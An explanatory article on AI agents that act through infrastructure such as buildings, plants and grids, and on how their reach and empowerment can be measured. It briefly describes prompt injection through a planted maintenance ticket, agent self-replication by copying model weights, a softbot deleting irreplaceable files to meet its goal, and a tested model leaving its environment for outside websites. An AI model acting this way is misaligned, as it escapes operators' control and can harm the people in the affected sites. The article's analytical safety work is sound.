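# Stationary AI agents: risk and safeguards when an agent acts through infrastructure instead of moving

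## Background: from the thermostat to the AI agent that runs a site

A stationary AI agent is a system that pursues goals by sending commands to equipment, software or people, without moving a body of its own. It may run the heating of an office block, the valves of a chemical plant or a company's cloud accounts, and the computer that hosts it may be in another city. Engineers have wired fixed controllers to valves and motors for decades, and AI researchers were arguing in the early 1990s over whether an intelligent agent needs a robot's body. More recently, engineers have added language models that turn requests in ordinary words into commands.

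### The thermostat

A room thermostat is about the simplest stationary agent. Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, counted it as a robotic agent whose environment consists only of the temperature and whose single drive is to keep it within a range.

The thermostat has a sensor, a device that turns a physical condition into a signal; here it is a thermometer. It has a setpoint, the target value that the controller tries to hold, say 21 °C. And it has an actuator, a device that turns a command into a physical change, such as the valve on a radiator. The controller subtracts the measured temperature from the setpoint and moves the valve according to the difference. In one common scheme the valve opening is proportional to that difference:

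opening = K × (setpoint − measured temperature)

If K is 25 percent per degree and the room is at 19 °C, the valve is half open. When the room reaches 20 °C, the valve is only a quarter open. (Real controllers usually also correct for accumulated past error, because a purely proportional one tends to settle a little short of its target.) Engineers call this kind of control a closed loop. Each command changes the room temperature, the sensor measures the change, and the next command depends on the new reading. A heater on a timer has no such loop, so it gives the same heat on a mild day as on a freezing one.

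Turning the dial from 21 to 28 °C opens the valve fully without anyone touching it. The control loop responds the same way whoever or whatever sets the number. It regulates the measured temperature, which matches the room's temperature only while the sensor works. If the thermometer sticks at 19 °C, the valve stays half open however hot the room gets.

Larger sites run on the same principle with more sensors and actuators. In a factory or a water works, the controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that continuously repeats one cycle. *PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents with access to such controllers, describes the cycle: the PLC reads its sensors, evaluates its control logic using stored values and the operator's settings, and sends new commands to the actuators. The process's response becomes the input to the next cycle.

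In a building, the equivalent is a building management system (BMS), the software and controllers that run heating, ventilation, lighting, access and alarms. Many of these devices communicate through BACnet, a network protocol for building equipment. BACnet represents each device as a set of objects with properties, and each property has an access mode that determines whether other software can only read it or also change it. The standard has 60 object types, according to *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* (2026). They include access zones, groups of lifts and life-safety zones, as well as analogue inputs and outputs. Software that uses BACnet to control a radiator valve could therefore, in principle, use the same protocol for doors and lifts.

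### A language model above the controllers

A language model produces text, so it can describe how to warm a room but cannot open a heating valve by itself. *Beyond Formal Semantics for Capabilities and Skills* (2025) makes this point about a robotic factory cell, where a model may plan the task but cannot efficiently carry out the low-level operations without a standard way to invoke outside functions. A tool call provides a way to do this. It is a structured request that a language model uses to make other software do something, and it typically consists of a function's name and the values to pass to it.

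Developers increasingly write these functions to a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An MCP server lists what it offers, and the model's software can query that list while running, so nobody has to train the model on a particular pump or air handler. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes a server's resources, which are read-only data, from its tools, which are functions the model can call. This roughly matches the distinction between sensors and actuators, though a tool may also just fetch a reading.

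In a factory, the functions behind the server often use OPC UA, a communication standard for industrial automation. An OPC UA server exposes a machine's data and its callable operations, which engineers in this field call skills. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026) describes the agent that uses these skills as a loop in which the model receives context from its environment, selects a tool action, and repeats until it reaches the goal.

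Building agents already accept vague requests. *Context-aware LLM-based AI Agents for Human-centered Energy Management Systems in Smart Buildings* (2025) gives the example "It feels stuffy in the room, can you fix it?", which an agent can act on by changing the airflow and setpoint. To follow a simpler request from start to finish, suppose someone in a meeting room types that the room is cold, when the temperature and the setpoint are both 20 °C.

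1. The agent's software passes the message to the model, together with the list of tools and the conversation so far.
2. The model returns a tool call: write the value 22 to the temperature setpoint of that room.
3. The software around the model checks the call and executes it, which here means sending a write request over the building's network to the BMS.
4. On its next cycle the room controller finds a difference of two degrees where there had been none. With the K of the earlier example, it opens the radiator valve halfway.
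5. Hot water flows, the room warms and the sensor's reading climbs. The valve closes again by degrees.
6. The result of the tool call goes back to the model as text. The model then replies to the user or makes another call, for instance to read the temperature ten minutes later.

*Beyond touch-based human-machine interface* (2025) describes an industrial demonstrator of this development. Its developers configured a Siemens PLC with four parameters, including motor speed and temperature, and put an MCP server and an OPC UA client on a workstation beside it. They issued 50 commands in plain language, of which 15 changed one parameter, 15 changed two, ten changed three and ten changed all four. The language model ran either locally or in the cloud, and in the cloud version the model that chose the new motor speed could be a continent away from the motor.

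The controller runs an inner loop, which may repeat many times a second, and the model runs an outer loop, which takes seconds or longer per turn. The usual design therefore lets the model choose setpoints and leaves the valves to the controller. But designers can also have the model control the equipment directly. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes an earlier system by Vyas and Mercangöz in which language-model agents monitored sensor readings and adjusted actuator settings themselves in an industrial temperature task. It also describes a 2023 experiment by Song and colleagues, who used a language model as the controller of a heating, ventilation and air-conditioning (HVAC) system. With very little tuning, the model performed about as well as a controller trained by reinforcement learning (trial and reward).

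The outer loop also introduces prompt injection, a weakness that no thermostat has. Prompt injection is text that someone plants in material an AI reads so that the AI treats it as an instruction. For example, a sentence hidden in a maintenance ticket could lead an agent to make a tool call that no operator requested.

### Robots, softbots and immobile robots

Long before language models, AI researchers asked whether a system like this counts as a robot and whether it matters. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), Brooks, who built mobile robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objected to the way his field had worked since Shakey, a robot of the late 1960s. Shakey and its successors sensed the world, built a model of it, used the model to plan a route and only then moved. They were extremely slow and worked in mostly static surroundings that engineers had arranged for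 them. Brooks's first robot had no such model and kept referring to its sensors instead. He reported that it did better than one of the older machines on comparable tasks, with much less computation.

Brooks concluded that researchers should study intelligence in agents that are situated, meaning that the here and now of the world directly influences what they do, and embodied, meaning that they have bodies and experience the world directly. He gave two reasons for requiring a body. First, a researcher with a physical robot cannot assume that simulated perception is realistic or that movement errors will not matter, so only an embodied agent is "fully validated" for the real world. Second, he held that the symbols inside a program refer to nothing without physical grounding.

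The second reason looks weaker now that models trained largely on text can maintain a building's temperature. The first still holds, and it applies to stationary machines. The review *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (2026) includes among its minimum requirements for any deployment a test on data from a real building, with that building's sensor noise and names for control points.

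In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), Etzioni replied directly to Brooks. He accepted, for the sake of argument, that AI should study complete agents in real environments, but he considered robots neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for that research. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, in the sense that nobody built it as a toy for the agent. Experiments there cost less and spare the researcher problems of perception and movement. Brooks valued robots because they force the designer to face every detail of the physical world, but Etzioni considered this largely a distraction from planning and reasoning.

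*Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) defines a softbot, short for software robot, as an agent that interacts with a software environment by issuing commands and interpreting the feedback. Its effectors, the counterpart of actuators, are commands that change something, such as moving or compressing a file. Its sensors are commands that report something, such as listing a directory. The paper's own softbot, named Rodney (presumably after the roboticist Rodney Brooks), could take a standing order to keep every file in a shared directory readable by the group. Like a thermostat, it had a target condition, a way to measure it and a way to restore it. The paper also lists "mobility" among a softbot's properties, meaning that it could log in to another machine and start a copy of itself there, which copies software but moves no equipment.

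A later version worked across the internet. *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) lists its effectors, which included ftp for transferring files, telnet for operating remote computers, and mail. When asked to send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU (Carnegie Mellon University), the softbot had to find out which Mitchell and which files were meant and how to deliver them, and then plan the commands. A present-day agent with tool calls does much the same job, but it can read a description of the tool, whereas the softbot's programmers had to write a logical model of each command by hand.

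Softbots acted on files and messages. *Immobile Robots AI in the New Millennium* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) describes systems with a great deal of hardware, including networked building energy systems, chemical plant controls, power grids, reconfigurable traffic systems, satellite constellations and space probes. It calls them immobile robots, or immobots. The label fits even a probe that crosses the solar system, because the AI's intended job was to regulate the machine's complex internal functions through a vast network of sensors and to reconfigure it when parts failed, for decades if necessary.

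Williams and Nayak (1996), in *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems*, use as their working example Livingstone, a program that NASA selected for its Deep Space One probe. They explain it with a spacecraft that has two main engines and a web of valves between tanks and engines. If the engine in use overheats and fails, Livingstone infers the failure from sensor data, searches for the best set of valve commands to restore thrust, and opens a path to the other engine. They describe this as a control system that keeps the craft at the "set point" its goals define, much like a thermostat that maintains a configuration of valves instead of a temperature. In seven failure scenarios on a simulated spacecraft of 80 components, diagnosis and the choice of a repair each took about six seconds at most. Williams and Nayak wanted to show that symbolic reasoning could be fast enough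 to run inside a control loop, and that engineers could program such systems from models of their components.

None of this settled what counts as a robot. Franklin held that software with no physical body can be intelligent as long as it senses its environment and acts on it. In *Are Spaceships like HAL Robots or Just Really Comprehensive AI Systems?*, the roboticist Murphy (2020) recalls that agents in the 1990s were divided into software agents and physically situated agents, or robots, and considers that split an oversimplification even then. Murphy classes HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as a robot whose body is the entire ship. By that standard, the body of an agent that runs a building is the building, so calling the agent disembodied would be a mistake. Such a definition helps classify agents but does not establish how much harm they could do.

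### Harm as a separate question

Brooks and Etzioni disagreed about how to study and build intelligence. An agent that is a poor subject for that research could still cause harm, such as flooding a basement. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) does address harm, and it opens with two examples. A construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick on a busy highway. A softbot, told to bring disk use below 90 percent, does so by deleting irreplaceable files that it never backed up.

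Weld and Etzioni treated both cases the same way. Their main safety rule, dont-disturb, takes a condition C and requires that wherever C holds before the plan begins, it still holds after every step. For the softbot, C might be that every file either still exists or has a copy on tape. The planner then has to make the backup first, find another way to free the space, or refuse the order. A weaker rule, restore, requires only that the agent put things back by the end, where its goal allows, and would cover the steamroller. Both rules concern the state of the world after the agent acts and don't depend on the agent having a body, so the same wording could protect a file or an unlocked fire exit. However, the method assumes that the agent knows the initial state completely, is the only cause of change and can predict every effect of its actions, and all three assumptions fail within minutes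 in an occupied building.

Still, their pairing raises a question that the argument over robots had not addressed. Does an agent's danger depend on whether it has a body, whether it can move, or what its commands can affect? A small wheeled robot has a body and can travel, but it may be able to do little more than bump into furniture. An agent on a server that can write to a building's setpoints and door controls has no body and does not move.

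## Embodiment, mobility and reach told apart

Calling an agent embodied can suggest that it has a body, that it can move around, or that it can do physical damage, but these are separate properties. Embodiment means sensing and acting through a particular physical body. Mobility is the ability to change where one's actuators are. Reach is the set of outcomes an agent can bring about with its actuators, tools and permissions.

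### The definitions in detail

Researchers have often used "embodiment" more loosely than this. Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, distinguished six notions of it in cognitive science and AI. The broadest requires only that a system and its environment can disturb each other's states. Quick and colleagues, who offered this as a precise definition, gave the example of a granite outcrop in Antarctica, which is acted on by the wind and alters its flow. Software agents also meet that condition. Another notion requires a physical body, which excludes software agents but still admits chairs and tables. Also requiring sensors and motors would exclude furniture. Ziemke considered making that a separate notion but decided against it because it is hard to say how a sensor differs from any other channel of disturbance. The same difficulty arises with buildings, discussed below.

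Mobility needs a reference point, since a robot arm bolted to the floor still moves its gripper. The published edition of *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with some autonomy that performs locomotion, manipulation or positioning, so a robot need not travel. The draft of the next edition, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), reserves "mobile robot" for one "able to travel under its own control" and allows an industrial robot to be either fixed in place or mounted on a mobile platform. On this reading, the bolted arm has no mobility because it cannot travel.

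Robot engineers also use "reach" to mean how far an arm extends. ISO's related term, "maximum space", means the volume that a robot's moving parts, its gripper or other end-effector and the workpiece can sweep. For a mobile platform, it is the whole volume the machine could in theory travel to. Reach in the sense of where a robot's actions have effects can extend well beyond that volume. For example, if an arm in a car factory fits a brake badly, the resulting crash may happen in another country.

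Reach depends on both how many options an agent has and how much those options affect. The essay *agency from a causal perspective* calls the first degrees of freedom and the second influence, and notes that a thermostat can choose only the heater's output. An agent that can set a status light to a thousand colours has many options but almost no influence, while one that can only open or close a dam's floodgate could drown people with one of its two options.

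Reach is a set of outcomes, so it gives only a partial ranking of agents. If agent B can bring about everything agent A can and more, B has greater reach. A thermostat and a trading agent cannot be compared this way, so ranking them requires deciding which outcomes matter more. Reach also includes everything an agent could do, however unlikely, including by mistake or on an intruder's instructions.

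### Changing one at a time

Suppose a robot arm is bolted in front of two buttons that open and close a valve, and guards keep it from touching anything else. If a program that sends the same two commands over a network replaces the arm, the agent no longer has a body. Its reach is the same because it can still only open or close the valve, and its mobility is the same because neither the arm nor the program can move from place to place.

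If the arm is then put on wheels in a locked, empty room where the two buttons are still the only things it can affect, it gains mobility but no new reach. The example is artificial because a machine that can leave the room will usually find more to act on. Whether mobility adds risk for that reason or for others is a question for later.

Reach is the easiest of the three to change alone. If a building agent can change only the heating, an administrator can extend its reach by giving it write access to the door controls. The agent's hardware, location and intelligence stay the same. Zhu and Cai (2026) make the general point in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a model can reason well without authority to act, while a weak model can hold broad credentials.

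Published criteria for agents don't always separate these properties. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, puts navigation and tool use under one heading, "environmental interaction". An overall score under that heading could not show whether an agent was good at crossing a room or at changing a database.

### Copying software to another computer

In distributed systems, the word "mobile" has a second meaning that involves no physical movement. A mobile agent is a program that transfers its code and current state to another computer and resumes work there, while a stationary agent stays on the machine where it started.

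The usual worry with language models is that they will copy themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy needs the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), the application code and the software environment they run in. A model cannot normally read its own weights, but, as *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explains, an agent with a console and file system access could copy the file that holds them and start a new instance.

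Suppose an agent that operates a building's valves copies itself to a server in another city. The copy can operate the same valves if it has the original's credentials and a network route to the building, but not if it has neither. Copying does add reach if the new machine provides access that the old one lacked, for example because it sits on a factory's internal network. Conversely, a robot controlled by a remote server can cross a warehouse while its software stays on the server.

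### Seven hard cases

| Agent | Body | Mobility | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A thermometer and a valve | None | The temperature of one room |
| Bolted-down robot arm | Yes | None | Objects and people within its sweep, and whatever its products later cause |
| Warehouse robot with no network link | Yes | Yes, wherever it can drive | Shelves, goods and people along its routes |
| Building agent | Only if the building counts as one | None, unless it can dispatch a robot | Temperature, air, light, doors, lifts and alarms, as far as its permissions go |
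| Grid controller | Only if the grid counts as one | None | The electricity supply of everyone behind the breakers it can switch |
| Trading agent | None | None | The money in its accounts, and market prices if its orders are large enough |
| Model whose advice a person always follows | None | None, though the person can walk | Whatever that person is able and allowed to do |

The thermostat's reach depends on the room it controls. The same device whose reach looks trivial in one room can spoil the vaccines in a vaccine store.

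Without a network link, the warehouse robot has to carry its own software and cannot call on other systems, so its reach is roughly limited to the places it can drive to. Its mobility may also be narrow. ISO counts guided vehicles, which follow a predetermined path indicated by markers, as mobile platforms. It also notes that markers on floors and walls, or limits in the machine's internal map, can restrict where a platform goes.

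The building agent is harder to classify once it can send a cleaning robot down a corridor. The agent itself stays in place, but it now controls an actuator that travels, so by the definition it has mobility for as long as it has access to the robot. Controlling a lift does not give it mobility, because although the lift carries people between floors, it never leaves its shaft.

Sources disagree most about AI systems that only give advice. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) does not count simple chatbots as agents, partly because they typically lack meaningful impact on their environment. That is reasonable for a chatbot whose users weigh its answers and often ignore them. But if a plant operator always opens whichever valve the model recommends, the model can bring about the same outcomes as a program wired to the valves, only more slowly.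 An operator who sometimes refuses is a safeguard that the wired program lacks.

### Is the building a body or a tool?

Some architects treat buildings as robots. Kilian (2017), in *Autonomous Architectural Robots*, describes the Flexing Room, a skeletal enclosure the size of a small room whose 36 actuators change its posture in response to the people inside. Kilian writes that the robot "has turned from an object into enclosure". He also imagines an ordinary building with actuators on every door and window, and machine learning to discover new ways of ventilating it. An agent that senses and acts only through such a building fits the definition of embodiment fairly well, as does HAL in Murphy's example, with a spaceship for a body.

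Ziemke cites a similar argument about instruments from Hutchins, whose work on distributed cognition treats those in a cockpit as parts of the cognitive system. Ziemke also cites Wilson's remark that few theorists consistently hold the strong form of that view.

But a building agent's control over its equipment is less exclusive and less permanent than an animal's control over its limbs. The facilities manager and the fire panel may control the same fans, and an administrator can revoke the agent's access and assign it a different building on the same day. For most present-day building agents, the equipment therefore seems better described as a tool than as a body, although Kilian's room is closer to a body.

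Whether the building counts as the agent's body affects classification, and so whether a rule written for robots or embodied systems would apply. It doesn't affect reach, since the agent can open the same valves either way. An assessor who thinks of the building as the body may stop at its walls, when the agent's permissions might cover a single floor or forty buildings. Robot engineers have a practical way around the problem. ISO excludes the gripper from its definition of a manipulator, but its "industrial robot system" includes the gripper, the sensors, supporting equipment such as a weld controller, and the task program. A separate standard sets requirements for controlling hazards across that whole system.

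### The efficacy matrix

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe agents by autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy, which is close to reach, is an agent's ability to perceive its environment and have a causal impact on it. They grade it using two judgements.

The first judgement is how much the agent can change. An observation-only agent changes nothing. A constrained agent's effects are typically local, temporary and limited to a few parameters. An agent with intermediate impact can make noticeable, persistent changes across several parameters or systems, and one with comprehensive impact has nearly full control of the environment.

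The second is what kind of environment the agent acts in. A simulated environment has controlled boundaries, and its operators can often reset it. In a mediated environment the agent influences the real world only indirectly, through human intermediaries. In a physical environment it affects tangible objects without a human in between, and the results may be irreversible. The two judgements together give a grade. An agent that only observes gets E.0 wherever it is, and the others get between E.1 and E.5:

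| How much the agent can change | Simulated | Mediated | Physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensive | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |
| Intermediate | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Constrained | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |

The grades in the table are based on the sum of an impact score and an environment score. Constrained, intermediate and comprehensive impact count for 1, 2 and 3, while a mediated environment adds 1 and a physical one adds 2. Moving up one level of impact therefore adds as much to the sum as moving from a mediated to a physical environment.

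The warehouse robot moves shelves, so it belongs in the physical column. Its effects stay inside the warehouse and staff can put the goods back, which suggests constrained impact and a grade of E.3. A cautious assessor might consider that the robot could injure a worker and choose intermediate impact and E.4, the grade Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give a Waymo self-driving car.

A building agent that can adjust the heating of one zone between 19 and 23 °C also gets E.3, because it acts on the physical world without a human in between and its impact is constrained. If its owner adds write access to the ventilation, doors, lifts and alarms of the whole site, it can make lasting changes across several systems and moves up to E.4. With control of nearly everything in the building, it would reach E.5. It would not have moved or acquired new hardware at any stage.

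That fits Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples for E.5, which are fully autonomous humanoids and critical infrastructure controllers. A humanoid has a body and walks, while an infrastructure controller may be a program on a server, and the two share the top grade because of what they could do. The definition of physical environments is harder to apply, because it requires the agent to affect physical reality "through its own mechanisms". A valve the agent uses as a tool is arguably not its own, but reading the phrase that narrowly would also exclude infrastructure controllers from the physical column, so it must be meant broadly.

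The matrix is harder to apply to agents that act directly on digital records. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel introduce efficacy with two contrasts. One is between a financial adviser that can only recommend trades and a system that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. The other is between a medical AI that suggests diagnoses to a physician and one that administers treatment through connected devices. The medical pair fits well, because removing the physician moves the system from the mediated to the physical column and raises its grade by one. In the financial pair, the adviser is mediated, but the trade executor has no clear column. It moves real money, so its environment isn't simulated. No human carries out the trade, so it isn't mediated in the sense defined. It handles no tangible objects, so it isn't physical. An agent that deletes a hospital's appointment records also has no clear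 column.

An assessor could put the executor in the mediated column, arguing that money affects the physical world only once people act on it. But then removing the human from the trade would not change the column, even though that removal was the point of the contrast. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel come close to this problem when they grade Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tool use, a 2024 model, at E.3. They describe it as acting mainly through a mediated environment but able to shape the world "more directly" through calls to other software, a route for which the matrix has no column.

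Zhu and Cai cover this with a scale of "environmental coupling", which runs from resettable environments, to live digital services, to shared social and physical environments whose effects are hard to reverse. They note that a short call to other software may affect a live bank or hospital. They treat delegated authority as a separate dimension, which runs from making recommendations, to taking reversible actions with approval, to changing things directly. The trade adviser and the trade executor clearly differ on this dimension. Zhu and Cai don't combine the dimensions into a grade, so their scheme is better for describing agents than for ranking them.

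A second weakness of the matrix is that an agent's grade depends on how broadly its environment is defined. The environment of Franklin's thermostat consists only of temperature, which it controls almost completely, so it would earn E.5. If the environment is the whole building, the same thermostat is constrained and gets E.3. The published grades show the same ambiguity. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel credit AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, with complete mastery of its limited domain, yet grade it E.1 because it can affect nothing beyond the outcome of a game. That grade is sensible, but it depends on counting the world outside the game as part of AlphaGo's environment.

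They present the grades as heuristics for use before deployment and suggest adding speed of action, scale of impact and reversibility. These would separate cases that now share a cell. A wrong heating setpoint takes an hour to make a room unpleasant, and someone can correct it, whereas an unlocked door can let an intruder in at once. A deleted file can be restored if there is a backup but is otherwise lost permanently. For the impact scale, they mention empowerment as a possible numerical measure, defined as the most information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into what it later senses.

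## Measuring what an agent can affect

Empowerment is a numerical measure of an agent's options. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as something an animal or a robot might try to maximise when it does not yet know what it will need, with the motto "keep your options open". They did not intend it as a measure of danger, so using it to grade an agent's impact is a new use.

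### Information from actions to sensors

The definition treats the agent's surroundings as a communication channel. The agent sends a signal by choosing its actions and receives a signal through its own sensors some steps later. Empowerment is the most information that can pass along this channel.

The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Before a reading arrives, an observer is uncertain what it will be. Information theorists call the amount of that uncertainty entropy, written H. If the possible readings have probabilities p, then H = −Σ p log₂ p, which for k equally likely readings comes to log₂ k. Mutual information is the part of the uncertainty that disappears once the observer knows the action:

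I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Here A is the action, S is the later sensor reading, and H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the reading that remains when the action is known.

Suppose an agent has one lamp, a reliable switch and a light sensor. If it turns the lamp on half the time, the reading has one bit of entropy, and knowing the action removes all of it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If it turns the lamp on only one time in ten, an observer can usually guess the reading in advance, and the mutual information drops to 0.47 bits. The equipment is the same in both cases and only the agent's habits differ. To measure what the agent could do, whatever its habits, Klyubin and colleagues take the maximum over all possible distributions of actions, which information theorists call the channel capacity:

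empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

The term p(a) is the probability of each action or, over several steps, of each sequence of actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show in *Empowerment* that if every action has one certain outcome, the formula simplifies to the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about.

Three independent, reliable on/off actuators, such as a fan, a lamp and a pump, give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 outcomes. If the agent can sense all three, its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Each additional actuator of this kind doubles the number of outcomes and adds one bit.

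In the original example, a robot on an endless grid senses its own position and can stay put or step to one of the four neighbouring cells. In one step it can reach 5 cells, which gives 2.32 bits. Two steps allow 25 sequences, but many end in the same cell (left then right ends where staying put twice does), so the robot can reach only 13 cells, or 3.70 bits. After n steps it can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells. A fixed controller with four switches has 4 bits, more than this robot gets from two steps.

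Unreliable actuators lower the score. A valve that does the opposite of its command 10% of the time is what information theorists call a binary symmetric channel. Its capacity is 1 − h(0.1), where h(0.1) is the entropy of an event that happens one time in ten, or 0.47 bits. That leaves 0.53 bits. A 10% error rate removes nearly half the capacity because the agent can't predict which commands the valve will reverse. At a 50% error rate the capacity is zero. At 100% it is a full bit again, because a valve that always does the opposite is completely predictable.

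Errors accumulate when a command passes through several people. *Controllability of the Voter Model* (2019) applies the same formula to a line of voters who influence their neighbours, and finds that the capacity falls as the line gets longer and the noise increases. If an agent's on/off instruction goes through a manager and then a technician, and each independently reverses it 10% of the time, it arrives wrong 18% of the time and carries only 0.32 bits.

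### High scores for harmless options

The formula depends on how many outcomes an agent can produce and how reliably it can produce them, but not on how those outcomes affect people. Controlling a lamp with 256 brightness levels gives an agent 8 bits, provided the light sensor can tell all the levels apart, while controlling the one valve on a hospital's oxygen supply gives it only 1 bit, because the valve is either open or closed.

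Without a sensor on the oxygen line, the agent's empowerment falls from one bit to zero. Klyubin and colleagues demonstrated this effect by putting a box on the grid that the robot could push. The robot can reach 61 cells in five steps, which gives it 5.93 bits. When its sensor also reported the box's position, its empowerment rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because it could then bring about some 221 distinguishable combinations of its own position and the box's. When the sensor left out the box, its empowerment was 5.93 bits everywhere, although it could push the box just as far.

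*Empowerment*, a companion paper by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv from the same year, deliberately defines what an agent does purely by what it perceives. In their example, a neurosurgeon notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result, directly or indirectly, that control adds nothing to the patient's empowerment. The definition suits an animal choosing where to forage, but a safety assessor also needs to count the effects the agent cannot perceive.

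An assessor can avoid this problem by using sensors other than the agent's own. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) writes the sensor as a separate term that selects which parts of the future state count. An assessor could select only the hospital's oxygen pressure, for example. However, the method treats other agents' actions as noise, so two agents that keep overriding each other's commands to the same fans would each get a lower score, even though the fans could still do as much harm.

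The number of steps also matters. Salge and colleagues point out that in a maze of 100 cells, an agent with 100 steps can reach every cell from every other, so all positions score the same. With very few steps, the measure leaves out anything that happens slowly, such as a basement flooding.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score empowerment from 0 to 1, with constrained impact below 0.33, intermediate impact from 0.33 to 0.67, and comprehensive impact above that. But the original measure is in bits and has no fixed upper limit, so an agent that controls three on/off switches scores 3 bits. An assessor would have to divide by some maximum to get a value between 0 and 1, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not specify one. If the maximum is the entropy of everything the agent can sense, the three switches score 1.0 when there is nothing else to sense, but only 0.1 when the agent can also sense 27 on/off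 devices that it cannot change.

### Estimates for language-model agents

Nobody can list every sequence of actions open to an agent that browses the web. In *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) therefore dropped the maximum from the definition of empowerment and took their measurements while the agent behaved as it normally does. Their "effective empowerment" is the average mutual information between an action and the state a random number of steps later, given the current state.

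Text creates a further difficulty because two differently worded sentences can describe the same state. EELMA, a program by Song and colleagues, therefore converts each description into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. It then trains two scoring functions on recorded runs. One rates how well a later observation fits the current one, and the other rates how well it fits the current observation and the action together. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much the actions mattered. Song and colleagues tested these estimates on text versions of a small grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could calculate the true values. The rank correlation between estimates and true values was 0.80 to 0.94 (1 would mean an identical ordering).

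The next experiment tested four models, including GPT-4o and o3, on WebArena, a benchmark of realistic websites. On three of the four kinds of site, models with higher effective empowerment also earned more reward, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no such relationship, possibly because the hard part there was reasoning about prices. With all the sites pooled, the correlation was only 0.39.

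Some high scores had nothing to do with skill. In a customer-service test for a retailer, the smaller models made up invalid tool calls, and the variety of error messages they got back counted as influence. On the Reddit tasks, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment for outside websites in 40% of its runs, which raised its score even though it failed the tasks. That score is misleading as a measure of capability but useful for studying reach, because it shows that the agent got to websites the testers had not meant to include.

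In the experiment most relevant to safety, Song and colleagues altered a shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page and use them to log in. GPT-4o with a one-step memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. EELMA's estimate of mutual information averaged 0.268 bits when the agent typed valid credentials and −0.094 bits when it typed invalid ones. True mutual information cannot be negative, so the negative value comes from the approximation. EELMA had no information marking logins as important, so a monitor of this kind might flag the moment an agent gains access to something new.

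The figure of 0.268 bits does not show what the administrator's account controls. Effective empowerment also depends on the agent's behaviour, so a dangerous tool that the agent has never used adds nothing to it, even if a prompt injection could make the agent use that tool tomorrow. The measure does not capture influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions, as Song and colleagues note, so it leaves out most of what an adviser to a plant operator can do.

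### Power to attain particular outcomes

Another approach starts from a list of outcomes that matter. Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) criticises empowerment for leaving out whether people attain their goals. Their alternative uses the probability that a person would attain each goal on the list if they pursued it. The person's power is the logarithm of the sum of these probabilities, each first raised to an exponent greater than one to favour reliable success. Heitzig and Potham designed the measure to track how much power an AI assistant leaves to the humans around it, but the calculation would work for any agent.

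In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, proved how the two measures relate. They connect them through "goal revelation", the mutual information between a person's goal and the course of events, or roughly how much an onlooker could learn about the goal by watching. If no course of events satisfies two goals at once, then:

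floor calculated from capability-based power ≤ goal revelation ≤ empowerment

A person who is certain to attain whichever of four goals they choose must be able to produce four distinguishable courses of events, which requires at least log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. If success is less certain, the minimum is lower.

The converse does not hold. In one of the paper's examples, a person has four possible goals and three steps, and the assistant can offer either of two interfaces. The first is a board of seven switches that have no bearing on any of the goals. With eight options at each step (seven switches and doing nothing), it provides 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment but no chance of reaching a goal. The second freezes the switches and lets the person go straight to any goal, which provides only 3.70 bits but guarantees success. An assistant that tried to maximise the person's empowerment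 would pick the useless board, which is the same problem as with the lamp and the oxygen valve.

Goal revelation doesn't measure whether people get the outcome they want. With two goals and an interface that works 90% of the time, it is 0.9 bits. It stays at 0.9 bits if someone rewires the interface so that each request produces the other outcome, even though the user then never gets what they wanted. The same problem arises with the valve that always does the opposite of its command. Only the floor, which uses the chance of success, changes after the rewiring, falling from 0.53 bits to zero.

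Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, without irrelevant switches or rewired goals. The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, but the best state by empowerment was also the best by goal revelation in only 57.8% of the environments, and the best states by goal revelation and by the floor matched in 41.8%.

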